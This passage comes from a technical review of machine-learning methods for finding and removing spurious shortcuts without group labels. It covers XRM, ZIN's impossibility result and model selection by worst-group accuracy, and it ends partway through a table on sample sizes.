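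SELF therefore assumes that the two models rely on the shortcut to different degrees. If β₁ = β₂, the models agree everywhere and SELF has nothing to select. This could happen when a network learns both features at the same pace, as on Qiu, Kuang and Goel's hard staircase data, because the early and final checkpoints might weight the features in similar proportions.

On CivilComments, the early checkpoint need not be the more biased model. Worst-group accuracy fell during training, the opposite of what Just Train Twice requires. The table shows LaBonte and colleagues' worst-group accuracies. Their version of CivilComments merges all the identity categories into one, so the scores are not comparable with the 2021 results for Just Train Twice.

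| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, classes balanced | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Last layer retrained, classes balanced | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| SELF, random examples | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| SELF, misclassified examples | 92.6% | 83.0% | 62.7% | 72.2% |
| SELF, dropout disagreement | 92.3% | 85.7% | 69.9% | 68.7% |
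| SELF, early-checkpoint disagreement | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| DFR | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

Choosing examples by their disagreement with an early checkpoint came close to DFR on all four datasets, but choosing them at random did nearly as well on three. On average, disagreement scored only 2.5 points higher than random choice. The Waterbirds scores are weak evidence about whether the method finds the minority, because the held-out images came from the validation set, where each bird type already appears equally often on both backgrounds. AFR's 90.4% is better evidence because its held-out images came from the training set.

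LaBonte and colleagues suspect that misclassified examples are often too difficult or noisy to learn from without changing the earlier layers. After finetuning on the selected CivilComments examples, the network classified only 0.4% of them correctly. But its accuracy on the selected MultiNLI examples was just as low (0.2%). This variant still did better than disagreement on MultiNLI, so the explanation is incomplete.

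Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, conclude that AFR and class-balanced retraining work mainly by improving the group balance indirectly. Their experiments did not support their initial hypothesis that features of held-out examples are less tightly clustered by class than those of training examples, which might lead to a fairer boundary. When the held-out set had the same group balance as the training set, retraining the last layer did no better than ERM. So despite the strong results for random examples, last-layer methods still depend on giving the minority enough weight.

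SELF selects examples by disagreement, so a wrong label cannot make an example more likely to be selected, though SELF may still finetune on wrong labels by chance. Its best variant still uses an early checkpoint, taken 10%, 20% or 50% of the way through training, but that checkpoint only has to differ from the final network and need not have learned only the shortcut.

### Twin networks that amplify each other's mistakes

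AFR accepts whatever the trained network has learned, including the core features that help it classify minority examples correctly. *Cross-risk minimisation* (XRM), from Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, deliberately trains networks that rely more on the shortcut:

1. Split the training set randomly into two halves and train one of two "twin" networks on each.
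2. At every step, let each twin predict the labels of examples in the other's half. If a prediction differs from the training label, replace the label with the prediction, with a probability that rises with the twin's confidence.
3. After training, mark every example whose recorded label differs from either twin's prediction.
4. Combine these marks with the class labels to form pseudo-groups, and train a new model with a method such as group DRO.

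With k classes and confidence p in the predicted class, the probability of replacing the label in step 2 is

(p − 1/k) · k/(k − 1)

For two classes this is 2p − 1, so a pure guess (p = 0.5) never changes a label. If a waterbird on land is in the second twin's half and the first twin predicts "landbird" with 0.95 confidence, the label changes to "landbird" with probability 0.90. The second twin then loses a counterexample to the shortcut, relies more on the background, and becomes more likely to change similar labels in the first twin's half. On Waterbirds, nearly all the changed labels belonged to the two minority groups, and the number of changes levelled off as training went on.

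XRM avoids two problems with early snapshots. Each example is new to one of the twins, so memorisation cannot hide every minority example, and the amplification removes the need to stop training before the twins learn the core feature. The table compares worst-group accuracy using XRM's groups with worst-group accuracy using the true groups, for two ways of training the final model.

| Dataset | Group DRO, XRM groups | Group DRO, true groups | Balanced subset, XRM groups | Balanced subset, true groups |
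|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.1% | 86.5% | 77.7% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 89.1% | 88.3% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| MultiNLI | 72.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% | 52.4% |
| CivilComments | 72.2% | 73.8% | 44.6% | 71.1% |

XRM's groups were about as useful as the true ones when used with group DRO. They were much worse than the true groups for training on balanced subsets of Waterbirds and CivilComments, though better on MultiNLI. Group DRO may be less sensitive to errors in the groups because it keeps all the data and adjusts the group weights during training, so these results don't show that XRM recovers the true groups.

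Like Learning from Failure, XRM's amplification requires the shortcut to be easier to learn than the core feature. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this on two sets of coloured digits in which colour was the core feature and shape the shortcut. XRM followed by group DRO scored 40% and 57%, while ERM scored 75% and 85%. The twins presumably amplified colour, so the final model learned to avoid the feature it should have used.

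Wrong labels are also a problem for XRM, because step 3 marks a mislabelled image as a minority example when a twin predicts its true class. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that CrossSplit, a method for training with noisy labels, treats the same kind of confident mistake on held-out data as a sign that the label is wrong. Such a mistake is therefore not enough to tell a mislabelled example from a minority example.

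### Testing how fragile a prediction is

To find the minority without a held-out set or a second model, Kumar's method blurs every training image with a filter about a tenth of the image's width and flags the images whose predicted class changes. It then splits each class into flagged and unflagged pseudo-groups, and trains a new network with the four pseudo-groups sampled equally.

Kumar assumes that a converged network classifies majority images by a shared rule but memorises minority images one by one, which makes its predictions for them more fragile. In preliminary experiments, the two groups were harder to separate at earlier checkpoints, as expected if the separation depends on memorisation. The method therefore works after the network has stopped making the training errors that early-snapshot methods rely on.

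In a single run on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when Kumar used the true groups. Accuracy rose by 23.5 points on waterbirds on land but by only 3.2 on landbirds on water, compared with 11.9 for landbirds on water with the true groups. Errors in the flags partly explain this uneven improvement. They caught about 70% of the minority examples, but little more than a third of the flagged examples were in the minority. The flagging rates in each group imply that when the pseudo-groups are sampled equally, about 82% of the weighted landbirds are still on land and 73% of the weighted waterbirds are still on water. The correction is therefore weaker for landbirds, while waterbirds also benefit from class balancing.

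Blurring may also work because it removes the fine details of the bird but leaves the colour and rough layout of the background. If the network uses both the bird and the background, blurring a waterbird on land could switch the prediction to "landbird" without any memorisation. This explanation also fits the results at earlier checkpoints, where a network that already follows the background misclassifies such images before they are blurred, so blurring cannot make a correct prediction wrong.

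If this second explanation is right, the method needs a shortcut that survives blurring. A background does, but a small hospital marker on an X-ray might not, and blurring could then change the predictions for majority images instead. Kumar tested only one dataset with one random seed and did not vary the strength of the blur, so we can't tell from the experiments which explanation is right. If the model has memorised a wrong label, blurring could also change that prediction, and the method would then flag mislabelled images along with the minority.

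### Separate scores for the shortcut and the core feature

Fazla and Hashemi use losses from the whole of training to choose a small subset of the data. Their method, *memorisation-guided debiasing*, scores each example twice, because a single loss mixes the difficulty of the bird with that of its background:

1. Train a biased network that gives more weight to the examples it finds easy. Each example's average loss over all epochs is its shortcut score.
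2. Freeze this network and train a second one, adding the logarithm of the biased network's probabilities to the second network's outputs. The average loss in this stage is the core score.
3. Cluster the examples by their losses in the first stage. Fill the subset first with random examples from the high-loss cluster, then with examples from the other cluster, chosen by their core scores.
4. Train an ordinary network on the subset, with the classes balanced.

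The addition in step 2 pushes the second network towards the core feature. If the biased network uses only the shortcut and assigns a probability of 0.95 to the class it indicates, each minority example at first has 19 times as much influence on the second network's updates as each majority example. The same ratio arises in ordinary training once a network has learned the shortcut.

The average loss approximates a *memorisation score*, which measures how much a model's prediction for an example depends on whether the model trained on that example. The table gives worst-group accuracy for subsets containing 10% of the training data. The random subsets were drawn using the true group labels, with equal numbers of examples from each group.

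| Dataset | ERM, all data | Random 10%, true groups balanced | Memorisation-guided 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 92.7% | 91.9% |
| Coloured digits | 56.6% | 71.7% | 83.4% |
| MetaShift | 73.2% | 70.1% | 79.4% |
| UrbanCars | 66.0% | 84.0% | 84.3% |

The 10% size suits Waterbirds particularly well. It amounts to about 480 images, twice the size of the minority, so a perfect first stage would give a subset with equal numbers of majority and minority images. On the coloured digits, where ρ is 0.995, even a perfect selection would lower ρ only to 0.95. Results on the coloured digits and MetaShift were better than with the true groups, which suggests that the choice of examples within each group also matters, though the score for random subsets of the digits varied widely between runs.

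This method still relies on the early-learning assumption, because the first network must learn the shortcut faster than the core feature, although, like TAB, it does not need the groups to separate at a single epoch. In Fazla and Hashemi's own model of training speed, two equally strong features fail this condition whenever ρ is below 1, so the first network's losses may not separate the groups. Wrong labels can also raise an example's loss throughout the first stage. The method then draws at random from the high-loss cluster without using the core scores, so this step does not filter out mislabelled examples.

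## Can the data alone show which feature is spurious?

EIIL and XRM both removed the wrong feature when the core feature was easier to learn than the shortcut. No algorithm can rule out this error from the training data alone. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) studies data that mixes several environments, such as different hospitals, without recording which environment each example came from. It proves that the distribution of such data does not determine which feature is spurious.

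### Two explanations for the same digits

Their example has coloured digits in two classes. The shape matches the label for 75% of the digits and the colour for 85%, and among digits with the same label, shape and colour are unrelated. Two processes could have produced this data:

1. The shape determines the label, except that 25% of the labels are wrong. Someone then prints each digit in a colour that matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
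2. The colour determines the label, except that 15% of the labels are wrong. Someone then picks a shape that matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

| Process | Environment | Shape matches label | Colour matches label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape is the core feature | First | 75% | 80% |
| | Second | 75% | 90% |
| Colour is the core feature | First | 80% | 85% |
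| | Second | 70% | 85% |
| Either process | Both, mixed equally | 75% | 85% |

With environment labels, the core feature is the one whose match rate stays constant across environments. The two processes give the same data if those labels are missing. In each, shape and colour both match the label for 63.75% of the digits, only colour matches for 21.25%, only shape for 11.25%, and neither for 3.75%.

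The general theorem relies on the fact that one can generate the same variables in a different order. Let c be the core feature, s the shortcut and y the label. An alternative process draws s first, then y given s, then c given both, and

P(s) P(y | s) P(c | y, s) = P(c, s, y)

The data has the same distribution as before, but now s produces the label and c does not. Lin and colleagues define core features as the direct causes of the label, so s is now the core feature and c is the spurious one. More data of the same kind can't distinguish the two cases, because their distributions are identical.

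The labels in the Waterbirds training set could also describe the background. Under that interpretation, annotators mislabeled 5% of the images, and the bird matches the label in every image, including the mislabeled ones. People reject this interpretation because they know what "waterbird" means, but a network receives only images and class numbers.

### Which feature do the methods remove?

Lin and colleagues trained several methods on both versions of the digits. In each test set, the shortcut matched the label 10% of the time.

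| Method | Environment labels | Test accuracy, shape is core | Test accuracy, colour is core |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

A classifier that used only shape would score 75% on the first test set and 10% on the second, roughly as EIIL did. One that used only colour would score 10% and 85%, roughly as ERM did. EIIL gained 53 points over ERM on the first task and lost 62 on the second. A user could not have predicted this reversal from ERM's training accuracy, which was 86.4% on the first task and 86.3% on the second.

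Methods that make the early-learning assumption choose between the two features by treating the one the network learns first as the shortcut. If colour is the core feature and Just Train Twice's first model relies on it, the model's mistakes are exactly the 15% of digits with wrong labels. Giving each of these a weight of 0.85/0.15 = 5.7 makes colour useless for predicting the labels, while shape still matches the label in 75% of the weighted data. The final model therefore learns shape, which fails at test time.

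One possible defence is to use such methods only on harmful shortcuts. Nam and colleagues call a shortcut *malignant* if training on the biased data lowers accuracy on unbiased data, and *benign* otherwise. *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations* (2022) adds that a malignant shortcut must be strongly correlated with the label as well as easier to learn. In its experiments on coloured digits, networks still recognised the digits at lower values of ρ, but their accuracy fell to 10% at ρ = 0.999. But to call a shortcut malignant, one must already know that it is a shortcut. ERM prefers colour in both of Lin and colleagues' tasks, and this is a fault in only one of them.

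EIIL has the same problem because its reference model may have learned the core feature, as it did on Creager and colleagues' digits when they flipped few labels. Colour matches the recorded label of those digits 85% of the time on average, so shape predicts the label better than colour when fewer than 15% of the labels are flipped. EIIL matched or beat IRM with the supplied environments when more than 20% were flipped. Between 10% and 20%, it did worse than IRM but still better than ERM.

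Lin and colleagues found a similar switch in artificial data where the shortcut's reliability changes halfway through a time period. The core feature indicates the correct label 90% of the time throughout. The table shows the lowest accuracy over four test sets with different shortcut reliabilities. ZIN, their own method, also receives the time of each example.

| Average reliability of the shortcut | ERM | EIIL | ZIN | IRM, true environments |
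|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 57.3% | 16.8% | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| 90% | 42.0% | 46.7% | 82.9% | 83.3% |
| 95% | 23.4% | 53.8% | 75.9% | 76.5% |

EIIL was 40 points worse than ERM when the core feature was the better predictor and 30 points better when the shortcut was.

### Adding information about the environments

ZIN uses auxiliary information Z, such as the time or place at which someone recorded an example. Like EIIL, it looks for a partition that makes the classifier look inconsistent, but the partition can depend only on Z. ZIN then chooses features that keep this quantity low:

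loss on all the data + λ Σ (loss of the shared classifier in environment k − loss of a classifier fitted to environment k)

The sum runs over the inferred environments, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the features include a shortcut whose reliability varies with Z, separate classifiers do better than the shared one, so the penalty rises.

Write H(y | ·) for the uncertainty that remains about the label, and e(Z) for a partition based on Z. Lin and colleagues give two conditions:

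1. H(y | c, e(Z)) = H(y | c) for every partition. Once the core features are known, Z adds nothing about the label.
2. For every spurious feature s, some partition makes H(y | s, e(Z)) smaller than H(y | s) by at least a fixed amount. The reliability of each shortcut must vary with Z.

Both conditions hold for the digits when shape is the core feature and Z reveals the environment. The uncertainty about the label given the shape is 0.811 bits, whether or not the environment is known. The uncertainty given the colour falls from 0.610 to 0.595 bits when the environment is known, a small difference but enough in principle.

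Under these conditions and some technical assumptions, ZIN selects exactly the core features for a suitable λ. If the first condition fails, it leaves out some core features, and if the second fails, it keeps a shortcut. The conditions are necessary for ZIN, but another method may need different ones.

The first condition fails if the algorithm can assign each training example to any environment. It could then put each class in its own environment, so the environment would determine the label and every feature would look unstable, including the core feature. EIIL assigns examples individually, so the ZIN theorem's guarantee does not apply to it.

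Lin and colleagues tested the conditions on data with two spatial coordinates, where the shortcut's reliability varied along only one. ZIN's worst accuracy was 77.2% when it used that coordinate and 16.8% when it used the other, close to ERM's 16.6%. When the partition could depend on the inputs and labels, ZIN's worst accuracy was 58.9%, almost the same as EIIL's 58.7%.

To use ZIN, a practitioner has to know that Z is not a direct cause or effect of the label, and that any connection between the two runs through the core features. This can be hard to judge. In a CelebA task of predicting whether a person is smiling, with sex as the shortcut, ZIN's worst accuracy rose from 47.6% with one extra annotation to 67.3% with seven. One of the seven was "high cheekbones", which annotators probably notice more often in smiling faces, so it may violate the first condition. When the task was to classify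 land cover in satellite data from Africa after training on other continents, ZIN scored 66.1% with location as Z and 62.5% with climate, while EIIL scored 64.8%. Lin and colleagues say the score was lower with climate because climate itself helps predict land cover.

### Replies that need no auxiliary information

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, object that such information is often unavailable and that one cannot verify ZIN's requirements without more assumptions. For graphs, such as molecules, they propose two assumptions. The shortcut's reliability must differ between environments, and the shortcut must be either stronger than the core feature in every environment or weaker in every environment.

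The second assumption excludes cases where, for example, a core feature is right 80% of the time and a shortcut is right 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. Both average 80%, so swapping them leaves the mixed data unchanged. The assumption doesn't seem to resolve Lin and colleagues' counterexample, although Chen, Bian and colleagues write that it also does this. Colour is the stronger feature in both environments of both digit processes, so both processes satisfy the assumption, yet they produce the same data.

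Their method, GALA, nevertheless worked well on artificial graphs with a core feature of strength 80%. It scored 83.7% against ERM's 75.7% when the shortcut's strength was 70%, and 76.4% against 51.4% when it was 90%. These results do not contradict the impossibility theorem, because no two of the test datasets exactly swap the strengths of the core feature and the shortcut. GALA's own theorem also assumes that the size of the core part of each graph is known, which may supply some of the missing information.

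Tan, Yong and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, infer the environments from attributes that are independent of the label, and prove that this works under certain conditions on the data. A practitioner can test whether an attribute is independent of the label. But independence alone does not establish ZIN's first condition, because such an attribute can still help predict the label when combined with the core feature.

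### Do the groups expose every shortcut?

Even a reference model that uses only shortcuts may not lead to useful groups. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the core and spurious features are independent given the label, and derives two criteria that the groups must meet.

Under the *falsity exposure* criterion, any function of the spurious features that has the same relationship to the label in every group must carry no information about the label. Otherwise the final model can use that function without penalty.

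Splitting the data into majority and minority groups can violate this criterion when there are two shortcuts. Suppose the classes are equally common, and the background matches the label 90% of the time and a second object 80% of the time, independently given the label. A reference model that makes the best prediction from both follows the background when they disagree, so its mistakes are the images with a misleading background. The second object matches the label in 80% of the images in each group, so invariant learning does not rule it out.

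The *label balance* criterion requires the classes to have the same proportions in every group. When Chen, Xiong and colleagues applied EIIL's partition to MNLI, the ratio of one label to another was 2.87 in one group and 0.17 in the other. Suppose a classifier that uses only core features gives some output four times as often for the first label as for the second. Considering only these two labels, an example with that output has a 92% chance of having the first label in one group and a 40% chance in the other. The invariance penalty would penalize the classifier for this difference, even though it uses no shortcut.

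Their method, SCILL, meets both criteria if the reference model captures all the shortcuts and nothing else. It divides the data into strata within which the reference model's output no longer predicts the label, then weights the examples to give every stratum the same class proportions. In the example with two shortcuts, each combination of background and object would get its own stratum, so neither could help predict the label within a stratum.

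They tested this on digits with a colour and a patch as shortcuts. A perfect classifier would score 75%. The scores below are for settings chosen on data from the test distribution.

| Method, with IRM except for ERM | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 54.5% |
| EIIL | 63.6% |
| True majority and minority groups | 63.9% |
| SCILL | 67.5% |
| SCILL, reference model given both shortcuts | 70.2% |

EIIL scored only 0.3 points higher when given the true majority and minority groups, so better group inference would hardly have helped it. Class balance mattered too. When the researchers unbalanced the classes in the last variant, its accuracy fell from 70.2% to 59.4%.

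SCILL does not avoid the impossibility theorem, because it needs a reference model that the data alone do not supply. For MNLI, the researchers used a model trained on hand-crafted features of sentence structure, so people had already decided which kind of feature to distrust.

### How different must the environments be?

Even when the environments are known, they must differ enough to identify the core features. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) proves that the core features are identifiable if leaving one out or adding a shortcut makes the relationship to the label vary between environments. The proof also requires that shortcuts not exactly compensate for a missing core feature.

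Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure how different the environments need to be in a linear model with Gaussian noise. The inputs have d dimensions, of which k belong to the core feature. In environment e, the spurious part of the input is

μₑ y + noise

where μₑ describes how the shortcuts relate to the label y. If μₑ is the same everywhere, no amount of data identifies the core feature. If the differences between the μₑ cover all d − k spurious dimensions, the core feature is identifiable apart from exceptional coincidences. This requires at least d − k + 1 environments, so two environments are enough for only one spurious dimension. Fewer can suffice if the problem has more structure.

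Let γ be the largest difference between environments in the expected value of any spurious feature, given the core feature. If the environments also differ sufficiently in every spurious direction, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (|E| γ²)

where |E| is the number of environments. Well below this threshold, no method reliably recovers the core feature. Well above it, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/(n|E|γ²), with n examples per environment. Halving γ quadruples the data required. Adding environments without increasing γ spreads the same total over more of them.

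By default, the simulations had four environments and 20 features, four of them core. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of correctly selected features from 20%, the average for choosing four at random, to 100%. The general condition requires 17 environments, but the methods in these simulations had to choose among separate features rather than find arbitrary directions.

Even when the data are sufficient to identify the core feature, finding it may take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues construct cases where an exhaustive search finds the core feature but no efficient algorithm can, if a related search problem is as hard as they assume. They stress that these are worst cases and don't describe typical datasets. In their simulations, the best efficient method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search.

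### What can a practitioner check?

Practitioners can easily check label balance by counting the classes in each group. They can also test whether a named feature's relationship to the label changes with Z. Falsity exposure and ZIN's first condition are harder to check because they refer to the complete set of spurious or core features, which practitioners are trying to find.

*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) tests whether the input features carry information about the constructed environments, and requires at least 0.05 nats (0.07 bits) from the most informative feature. Otherwise, the invariance penalty would have nothing to act on. It also compares how much information the environment carries about the label and about an ERM model's predictions. A difference near zero suggests that the environment is related to the label only through the inputs. But the inputs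 contain both the core feature and the shortcut, so passing this test does not show which one is spurious.

Zhou and colleagues suggest estimating the diversity of the environments from an ERM network's features. For each feature, they subtract its lowest correlation with the label in any environment from its highest. The estimate is the median of these differences. If it is small, they recommend collecting data from more varied environments before collecting more data of the same kind. However, the median can miss a shortcut that affects only a few features, and their supporting analysis assumes that at least half of the spurious features vary substantially.

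Their results on real images are also hard to interpret. On Waterbirds, the estimate rose from 0.22 to 0.42 between two settings, and IRM's worst-group accuracy rose from 74% to 86%. But the shortcut was weaker in the second setting, and ERM improved even more, from 68% to 84%.

This check is meaningful only for environments that someone recorded independently of the model. If EIIL splits the digits by whether colour matches the label, the correlation between colour and label is 1 in one group and −1 in the other, regardless of whether colour is the shortcut or the core feature. A large range would show only that EIIL had produced the kind of partition it is designed to find. Deciding whether to remove colour still requires outside information, such as genuine environment labels or an expert's knowledge of the task.

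## Can these methods be tuned without group labels?

A method that trains without group labels may still need them for tuning. Just Train Twice (JTT) requires a stopping epoch and a weight, Learning from Failure (LfF) requires a value for q, and nearly every method requires choosing which checkpoint to keep. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues list 16 methods that train without group labels, nine of which use them for validation. Those labels identify the shortcut feature, which cannot be determined from the training data alone.

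### Why average accuracy picks the wrong model

Without group labels, the obvious way to choose a model is by its average validation accuracy, which can hide poor accuracy on the minority because validation data usually comes from the same source as the training data and contains the same shortcut. At ρ = 0.95, majority accuracy has 95% of the weight in this average, so losing one point on the majority cancels a gain of 19 points on the minority.

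Kumar's two Waterbirds networks illustrate the problem. When the four groups appear in their training proportions, the ERM network has an average accuracy of 97.0%, and the network trained with rebalanced groups has 95.3%. Selecting by average accuracy would pick the ERM network, although its worst-group accuracy is 57.3%, compared with 85.8% for the other network.

The same thing can happen within a single training run. While Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' Waterbirds network was unlearning the background, its average validation accuracy fell for a while. Early stopping ends training when validation accuracy stops improving, so it could end the run then and return a checkpoint that relies more on the background than later ones would.

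The standard Waterbirds validation set makes tuning without group labels look easier than it is. The set is balanced, so average accuracy on it already favors networks that ignore the background. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore weight the validation images to match the training proportions. Tuning on the unweighted set benefits from group information even if no group labels are used.

### The price of unawareness

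To measure what a method loses without group labels for tuning, the same team defines its *price of unawareness* as

(best test worst-group accuracy among all settings tried) / (test worst-group accuracy of the setting with the highest average validation accuracy)

A price of 1 means nothing is lost. The table shows the prices on Waterbirds. It includes MaskTune, which hides the parts of each training image that an ERM network relies on most and then continues training. The last column is the price multiplied by the accuracy of the selected setting, so it is approximate.

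| Method | Price | Selected setting | Mean of all settings | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.03 | 44.9% | 27.2% | 46% |
| Learning from Failure | 1.32 | 51.1% | 51.7% | 68% |
| Just Train Twice | 1.36 | 44.5% | 49.6% | 60% |
| MaskTune | 1.53 | 35.7% | 46.8% | 54% |
| TAB | 1.00 | 55.9% | 55.9% | 56% |

For JTT and MaskTune, choosing a setting at random would have done better on average than choosing by validation accuracy. The same was true of JTT and LfF on CelebA, but on the two coloured-digit tasks validation accuracy did slightly better than a random choice for both methods. JTT's price ranged from 1.08 to 1.36 across five datasets, while LfF's reached 5.26 on the odd-or-even task.

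In an initial Waterbirds experiment, the JTT, LfF and MaskTune models with the highest validation accuracy had worst-group accuracy similar to or lower than ERM's. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues conclude that these models had not been debiased at all. In the main comparison, shown in the table, the worst-group accuracy of JTT and MaskTune was again similar to or lower than ERM's, but LfF's was six points higher.

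A method can show only a small gap between tuning with and without group labels and still work poorly, because the gap compares the method only with itself. ERM's gap is close to 1 because none of its settings did well. The gap also depends on which settings the researchers try. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues got much better results from ERM by tuning it with group labels, so a wider search might have given ERM a larger gap.

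### Selecting on inferred environments

One substitute for group labels is to infer groups in the validation data. Ghaznavi and colleagues do this in EVaLS (environment-based validation and loss-based sampling), the method that retrains the last layer on high-loss and low-loss examples. It chooses its settings as follows:

1. Divide the held-out data into one part for retraining and one for selection.
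2. Use EIIL to split the selection part into two environments on which the original network behaves inconsistently. Split each environment by class, which gives four environments for two classes.
3. Retrain the last layer with each candidate setting and keep the version with the highest accuracy in its worst environment.

The team also tried two simpler ways of splitting the selection data. One separates the examples the original network misclassifies from the rest. The other does the same after replacing the network's last layer with random weights. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test set.

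| Groups used for selection | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| True groups | 89.4% | 84.6% | 83.5% |
| EIIL environments | 88.4% | 85.3% | 82.1% |
| Mistakes of a random last layer | 88.7% | 78.1% | 82.4% |
| Mistakes of the original network | 82.1% | 48.4% | 79.2% |

The EIIL environments were almost as useful as the true groups. The CelebA result is better evidence than the Waterbirds result because the Waterbirds validation set is balanced.

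EVaLS may also be fairly easy to tune. On the selection data, its best and worst settings differed by about 10 points on Waterbirds and 16 on CelebA. The same environments worked less well for tuning Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR), whose worst-group accuracy fell from 90.4% to 82.6% on Waterbirds and from 82.0% to 72.5% on CelebA. So an inferred grouping that works for tuning one method may not work for another, even on the same data.

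Splitting by the original network's mistakes achieved only 48.4% on CelebA. Ghaznavi and colleagues explain that some of these mistakes come from wrong labels or corrupted images, so the selection can favour a model that does well on those. In theory, EIIL's best partition for two classes also separates mistakes from correct predictions. EIIL may have done better here because it stopped short of this optimum and left correctly classified images in both environments.

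The environments don't have to match the true groups exactly, but they must differ in their share of minority examples. Among CelebA's blond images, the share of men differed by 14 points between the two environments, so one environment was at least 14% men. In that environment's average accuracy, a one-point gain on women offsets a loss of at most about six points on men. In the blond class as a whole, it offsets a loss of more than 16 points.

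On CivilComments and MultiNLI, the minority's share differed between environments by only one or two percentage points in the classes that Ghaznavi and colleagues report. Each environment has almost the same group mix as its whole class, so worst-environment accuracy is a poor measure of accuracy on the minority. The team therefore considers these datasets outside the method's scope. But it needed group labels to measure the difference, so a practitioner without labels would not have known to exclude them.

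Inferred environments may work better than group labels for tuning when the labels cover only some of the shortcuts. In the dataset with two shortcuts and group labels for one, EVaLS reached 51.2% worst-group accuracy over both shortcuts when the unlabelled one matched the class 95% of the time. Selecting with the incomplete group labels gave 48.5%. The gap was similar for weaker shortcuts, but those results varied by more than four points between runs.

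### Pseudo-worst-group accuracy

Garg and colleagues tune their classification trees using groups taken from the tree. They measure *pseudo-worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy among the easy and hard branches from the first split, with each validation image counted in the branch that the tree predicts for it. An automated search tries 50 to 100 settings per dataset and keeps the one with the highest score. They also use the score to choose which checkpoint to keep after the first round and how deep to make the tree.

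Small changes in the score may be due to chance, so the rule for depth includes a statistical tolerance. A deeper tree passes if its score is at least

p* − 1.96 √(p*(1 − p*)/n)

where p* is the best score so far and n is the number of validation images in the worst branch. At p* = 0.82, the tolerance is 7.5 points for 100 images and 17 points for 20 images. With few images, the rule can therefore miss a real decline. On CelebA it worked well, choosing two rounds of training over three in four of five runs. True worst-group accuracy there averaged 86.1% after two rounds and 82.0% after three.

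Garg and colleagues also checked whether the score ranks checkpoints in the same order as true worst-group accuracy. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings, was 0.92 on CelebA, 0.90 on coloured digits, 0.87 on Waterbirds, 0.71 on ISIC and 0.43 on the digits with few 8s. These correlations are across checkpoints during training, so they are only indirect evidence that the score can rank different settings.

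The score also differs from worst-group accuracy. All images in a branch have the same predicted class, so a branch's accuracy is the share of those predictions that are right. Suppose a tree uses only the background and puts every image in an easy branch. On validation data with the Waterbirds training proportions, 98% of its landbird predictions and 85% of its waterbird predictions would be right. The pseudo-worst-group accuracy would be 85%, although the true worst-group accuracy would be zero.

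On the balanced validation set, only 22% of the same tree's waterbird predictions would be right, so the problem would be visible from the low score. Colour and class are also unrelated in the validation set for the coloured digits. The best evidence for the score is therefore the high correlation on CelebA, whose validation set is not balanced.

### Methods with nothing to tune

TAB avoids the selection problem because it adds no settings to those of ordinary training. Skipping the search also saves computation. On the digit-value task, one TAB run took up to 2.5 times as long as ERM, but the full search for JTT took 14.8 times as long as TAB.

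TAB has a price of 1.00 by definition because it has only one setting to choose from. Its 55.9% on Waterbirds is below what LfF and JTT achieved with their best settings. TAB is therefore a reasonable choice when no group labels are available, but another method might be better when there are a few.

TAB still depends on average validation accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used this measure to choose ERM's learning rate and weight penalty, which they reused for TAB, and to decide when to stop training TAB's final network. The price of 1.00 excludes any loss from these choices.

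### Can a selector detect that its assumption has failed?

EVaLS and the classification trees infer their validation groups from the behaviour of a trained network. If that network relied on the core feature, the groups will be wrong, and the selection score will not show the error.

For example, colour matches the label for 85% of Lin and colleagues' digits, and shape for 75%. Suppose the first network uses colour, and a selector splits the validation digits into two environments by whether colour matches the label. A classifier that uses colour scores 100% in one environment and 0% in the other, while one that uses shape scores 75% in both. Selecting by worst-environment accuracy therefore gives the classifier that uses shape.

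This is the right choice if colour is the shortcut. If colour is the core feature, the validation data and all the scores do not change, so the selector makes the same choice and rejects the classifier that would work after deployment.

Ghaznavi and colleagues accept that no method can identify the spurious feature without additional information. They say they aim to make a trained model robust to its reliance on shortcuts, given what it has learned, but someone still has to decide whether what the model learned is a shortcut.

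A selector can also fail because the network did not clearly learn the shortcut first. The digits with few 8s are a mild example, with a correlation of only 0.43. Garg and colleagues attribute this to weak simplicity bias, since the first round of training already classified many of the 8s correctly. The low correlation did little harm, because both ERM and the tree reached about 94% worst-group accuracy.

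The greater danger is data like Qiu, Kuang and Goel's hard Domino images, where the shortcut does harm but early mistakes do not help identify the minority. Neither EVaLS nor the trees have been tested on that dataset. If a selector relies on the same early mistakes as the training method, it would probably fail too. Group labels for a small validation set would provide an independent check, but only if someone already suspects the right shortcut.

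### How many labelled examples are enough?

Worst-group accuracy is noisy when the smallest group has few examples. In a group of 20, each image accounts for five percentage points of accuracy. The table shows the standard error (the typical size of the random error) for a model whose true accuracy on the group is 80%.

| Images in the group | Change per image | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
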